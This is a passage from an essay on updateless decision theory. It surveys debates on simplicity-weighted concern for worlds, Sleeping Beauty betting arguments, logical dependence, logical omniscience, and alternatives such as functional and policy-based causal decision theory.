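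A commenter asked when evolution could have made our ancestors care about all possible worlds, weighted by simplicity, and whether monkeys, fish or bacteria already did. He argued that organisms adapt to their actual environment, not to a mixture of every possible one. Garrabrant answered that in worlds where thinking in terms of simplicity works, evolution produces minds that think that way. That explains why people use simple theories, but it seems a weaker explanation of why they should care less about the inhabitants of complicated worlds.

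Dai suggested that one could avoid this apparent unfairness by caring equally about all the infinite strings of bits that might serve as a program's input. Each simple universe comes from a larger share of these strings than each complex one does, so simple universes would count for more without any inhabitant counting for less. He said that, as in 2009, he was not sure the caring view was right.

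*I like simplicity but not that much* accepts most of Garrabrant's view but doubts that people's concern for worlds falls as steeply with complexity as the universal distribution implies. In its thought experiment, a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that they live in an ensemble with no measure. If describing this event takes 1,000 extra bits, a world where it happens has only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the same world without it, so planning for it would be pointless. Yet the post's author finds it sensible to act as though existence matters until something like this happens, and only then to change course. This intuition gives slightly disorderly worlds far more weight than a strict simplicity rule would.

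The objective view still has defenders. According to *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, each of us is a random draw from all possible conscious beings, with a higher chance for those in simpler universes, so "simpler ones exist more". This would explain why the world is orderly, but it requires the arbitrary starting weights that troubled Dai. UDT does not supply an objective measure, but somebody who wants this explanation can add one and use it as the weights.

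### Probabilities of being an observer

UDT drops the requirement that an agent assign a probability to being at a particular observer-moment. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* explains one of the main arguments for doing without such probabilities, which uses a pair of bets on Sleeping Beauty's coin adapted from a 2010 paper by the philosopher Briggs. With convenient figures, the bets are:

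| | Heads (one awakening) | Tails (two awakenings) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet offered on Sunday | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet offered at each awakening | −$19 | +$6 each time |
| Total if she accepts everything | −$2 | −$2 |

On Sunday, Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the first bet is worth 0.5 × 17 − 0.5 × 14 = +$1.50 and she accepts. When she wakes, SIA reduces the probability of heads to 1/3. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she also takes into account that her choice at the other awakening after tails will be the same, which makes the tails payoff $12. The second bet then seems to be worth

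1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12 = +$1.67.

She accepts and is sure to lose $2 in total. A UDT agent gives the policy of accepting at every awakening a value of 0.5 × (−$19) + 0.5 × $12 = −$3.50, so it takes only the Sunday bet.

The post defends Beauty by separating two cases. If she can commit on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the later bet and avoid the loss without giving up SIA. If she cannot, then when she wakes she believes that tails is twice as likely as heads. By then she is choosing only whether to take the later bet, so the certain loss from the pair is not a reason to refuse it.

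The author also objects to letting betting problems settle what to believe. The problem comes from combining SIA with evidential decision theory and equal concern for one's other selves. Someone who rejects SIA for this reason would have to adjust their beliefs about the world according to how plausible they find evidential decision theory and how selfish they are. That seems a strange way to form beliefs, and it is a good reason not to treat UDT's success with such bets as refuting SIA.

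One reply to the post argues that an agent that expects to have more computing power later, and so doesn't want to fix every future action now, should instead modify itself to become updateless. If most agents do this, most observer-moments will belong to updateless agents, and it would be strange if hardly anyone followed the correct rule for updating. This suggests that the rule may have little practical use, but a rule for belief can be correct even if few agents use it.

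UDT also requires preferences that can be stated without reference to "me", which the list rarely discussed. Its utility function ranks histories of programs, and a history contains no marker for "me". If one of two copies of you is about to receive a prize, you may want to be the one who gets it, even though the other copy is just as good a person. The utility function can rank copy 1 getting the prize above copy 2 getting it, or the reverse, but if the copies don't know their numbers, it can't express the wish "I get it".

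Dai raised this problem in a list of open questions in 2023, noting that people seem to have such self-centred values. One answer is that a person should commit in advance to care about all her copies, because otherwise they will work against one another. But that requires her to change her values, which Dai's original account of UDT treated as given. He also wondered whether disputes about anthropic reasoning are disputes about preferences and, if so, where those preferences come from.

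### What counts as the same decision

The oracle of 2001 had to search every world for instances of itself. UDT replaces this search with logical dependence, which covers copies, rewritten programs and theorem-proving predictors. The agent does not need to decide whether any of them is conscious.

The agent therefore has to judge what depends on its choice instead of locating its instances. In simple cases, it can trace the connection through a program's code. In other cases, such as two people who think alike but have different brains, nobody has a general method for deciding how far one choice determines the other. Dai pointed out in 2023 that UDT assumes access to one's own source code and inputs as strings of symbols. Humans lack this access, so they cannot state the mathematical problem that UDT tells them to solve.

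People also disagree about what "if S returned Y" means. One approach has the agent condition on its output, as an evidential decision theorist would. Another uses a logical counterfactual, which supposes that one mathematical fact is different while holding certain others fixed.

The two can disagree. Suppose the designer of an AI and the designer of a prize machine consulted the same unknown digit of pi. If the digit is even, the AI tends to choose tea and the machine pays out. If it is odd, the AI tends to choose coffee and the machine pays nothing. An AI that conditions on its choice may take tea because choosing tea is evidence that the digit is even. An AI that holds the digit fixed will take whichever drink it prefers, because the drink does not affect the prize. Defenders of conditioning can reply that once the AI notices that it is inclined towards tea, choosing tea gives it no further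 evidence about the digit.

Judging dependence correctly does not ensure that a UDT agent does better than others. In the 2023 list, Dai described a population in which most agents follow UDT or the related timeless decision theory, a few follow causal decision theory, and random pairs play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Nobody knows which kind of opponent they face. With the prison sentences from Dai's amnesiac example and 1 per cent causal agents, the average sentences are:

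- UDT agents, who cooperate: 0.99 × 1 year + 0.01 × 10 years = 1.09 years
- causal agents, who defect: 0.99 × 0.25 years + 0.01 × 5 years = about 0.3 years

The UDT agents still do much better than they would if they all defected, in which case each would serve five years. One commenter argued that the causal agents benefit from belonging to a small group that cares only about itself, not from having a better decision theory. Dai replied that the situation is not symmetrical, because a few UDT agents among many causal ones would gain no such advantage. A causal agent in this population has no selfish reason to switch to UDT, which weakens the claim that UDT is simply an improvement.

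### How much an agent may know about logic

The assumption from the mailing list that UDT most clearly requires is that the agent is not logically omniscient. Dai argued in 2002 that an agent in an ensemble of every consistent universe would have no alternatives to compare if it knew all of logic. UDT has the same problem even with a single world program, because the output of S for a given input is a mathematical fact.

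The agent may need to be ignorant of very little. Before it chooses, it must not know its own output or any fact from which it could easily deduce that output. It can know the millionth digit of pi, or every theorem about prime numbers, if these reveal nothing about its choice. So the agent can be good at mathematics, but UDT still needs an account of how it should reason about the consequences of outputs it will not return.

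It is less clear how long an agent should stay ignorant of other mathematical facts. An agent that decides before thinking at all may not know enough to find a good policy, but one that thinks first and updates on every result may learn that it has lost a bet over a digit of pi and refuse to pay. In games, an agent may also gain an advantage by committing before it works out what its opponents will do. If every agent tries this, they may rush into incompatible commitments. Dai included this problem in his 2023 list and said it was unclear how to make even the most obvious solution work.

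### Theories that start from one world

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, does not assume an ensemble of universes. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results, given that other systems may compute or predict the same function. FDT keeps UDT's treatment of copies and predictors but uses ordinary probabilities about one world.

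In a comment on *Disentangling four motivations*, Dai said he did not object to calling FDT a version of UDT. But he had declined to co-author the 2017 paper because he did not endorse FDT as the best current theory or the main basis for further research. FDT uses logical counterfactuals, which he thought might be unnecessary if conditioning on the agent's output is enough. His disagreement was therefore about logical dependence, not FDT's lack of an ensemble.

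Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* goes further by building a similar theory on causation. In policy-based causal decision theory, exactly one possible act, one state of the world and one outcome are actual. The agent represents the situation as a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. To evaluate an option, it sets one variable directly and works out what changes further along the arrows.

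In standard causal decision theory, that variable is the act, and no arrow leads from it to an earlier prediction. Barnett instead adds the agent's policy to the diagram. For counterfactual mugging, one arrow can run from the policy to what the agent does after heads, and another to what Omega predicts after tails. Setting the policy to "pay" changes both. With the original credence of 0.5 for each result, the values of paying and refusing are again $5,050 and $100.

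The agent gets this answer only because it does not revise the credences after seeing heads. Barnett acknowledges that refusing to condition on some observations is counterintuitive but argues that predictors and simulations make it necessary. He also thinks it becomes a virtue when an agent must reliably assure others of what it will do.

This theory keeps almost nothing from the mailing list except the practice of evaluating policies by credences that certain observations do not change. It does not need other universes, a measure over them or probabilities of being an observer. Barnett assumes an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. The agent's choice is not a mathematical fact that it could deduce in advance, so the problem Dai identified in 2002 does not arise in the same form.

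The drawback is that a policy must be able to cause a prediction. If Omega made its prediction before the agent existed, it is hard to see what the policy was at that time, or how a causal arrow could lead from it to Omega. Barnett recognises that the theory has to explain what a policy is and when it exists. UDT avoids the question of timing because a mathematical connection has no date, but it needs an account of logical dependence, which it still lacks.

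By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. He recalled that it had looked at first like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once. Nobody knew then that the open problems would stay open so long. By this time he had mostly left decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how people might solve them.
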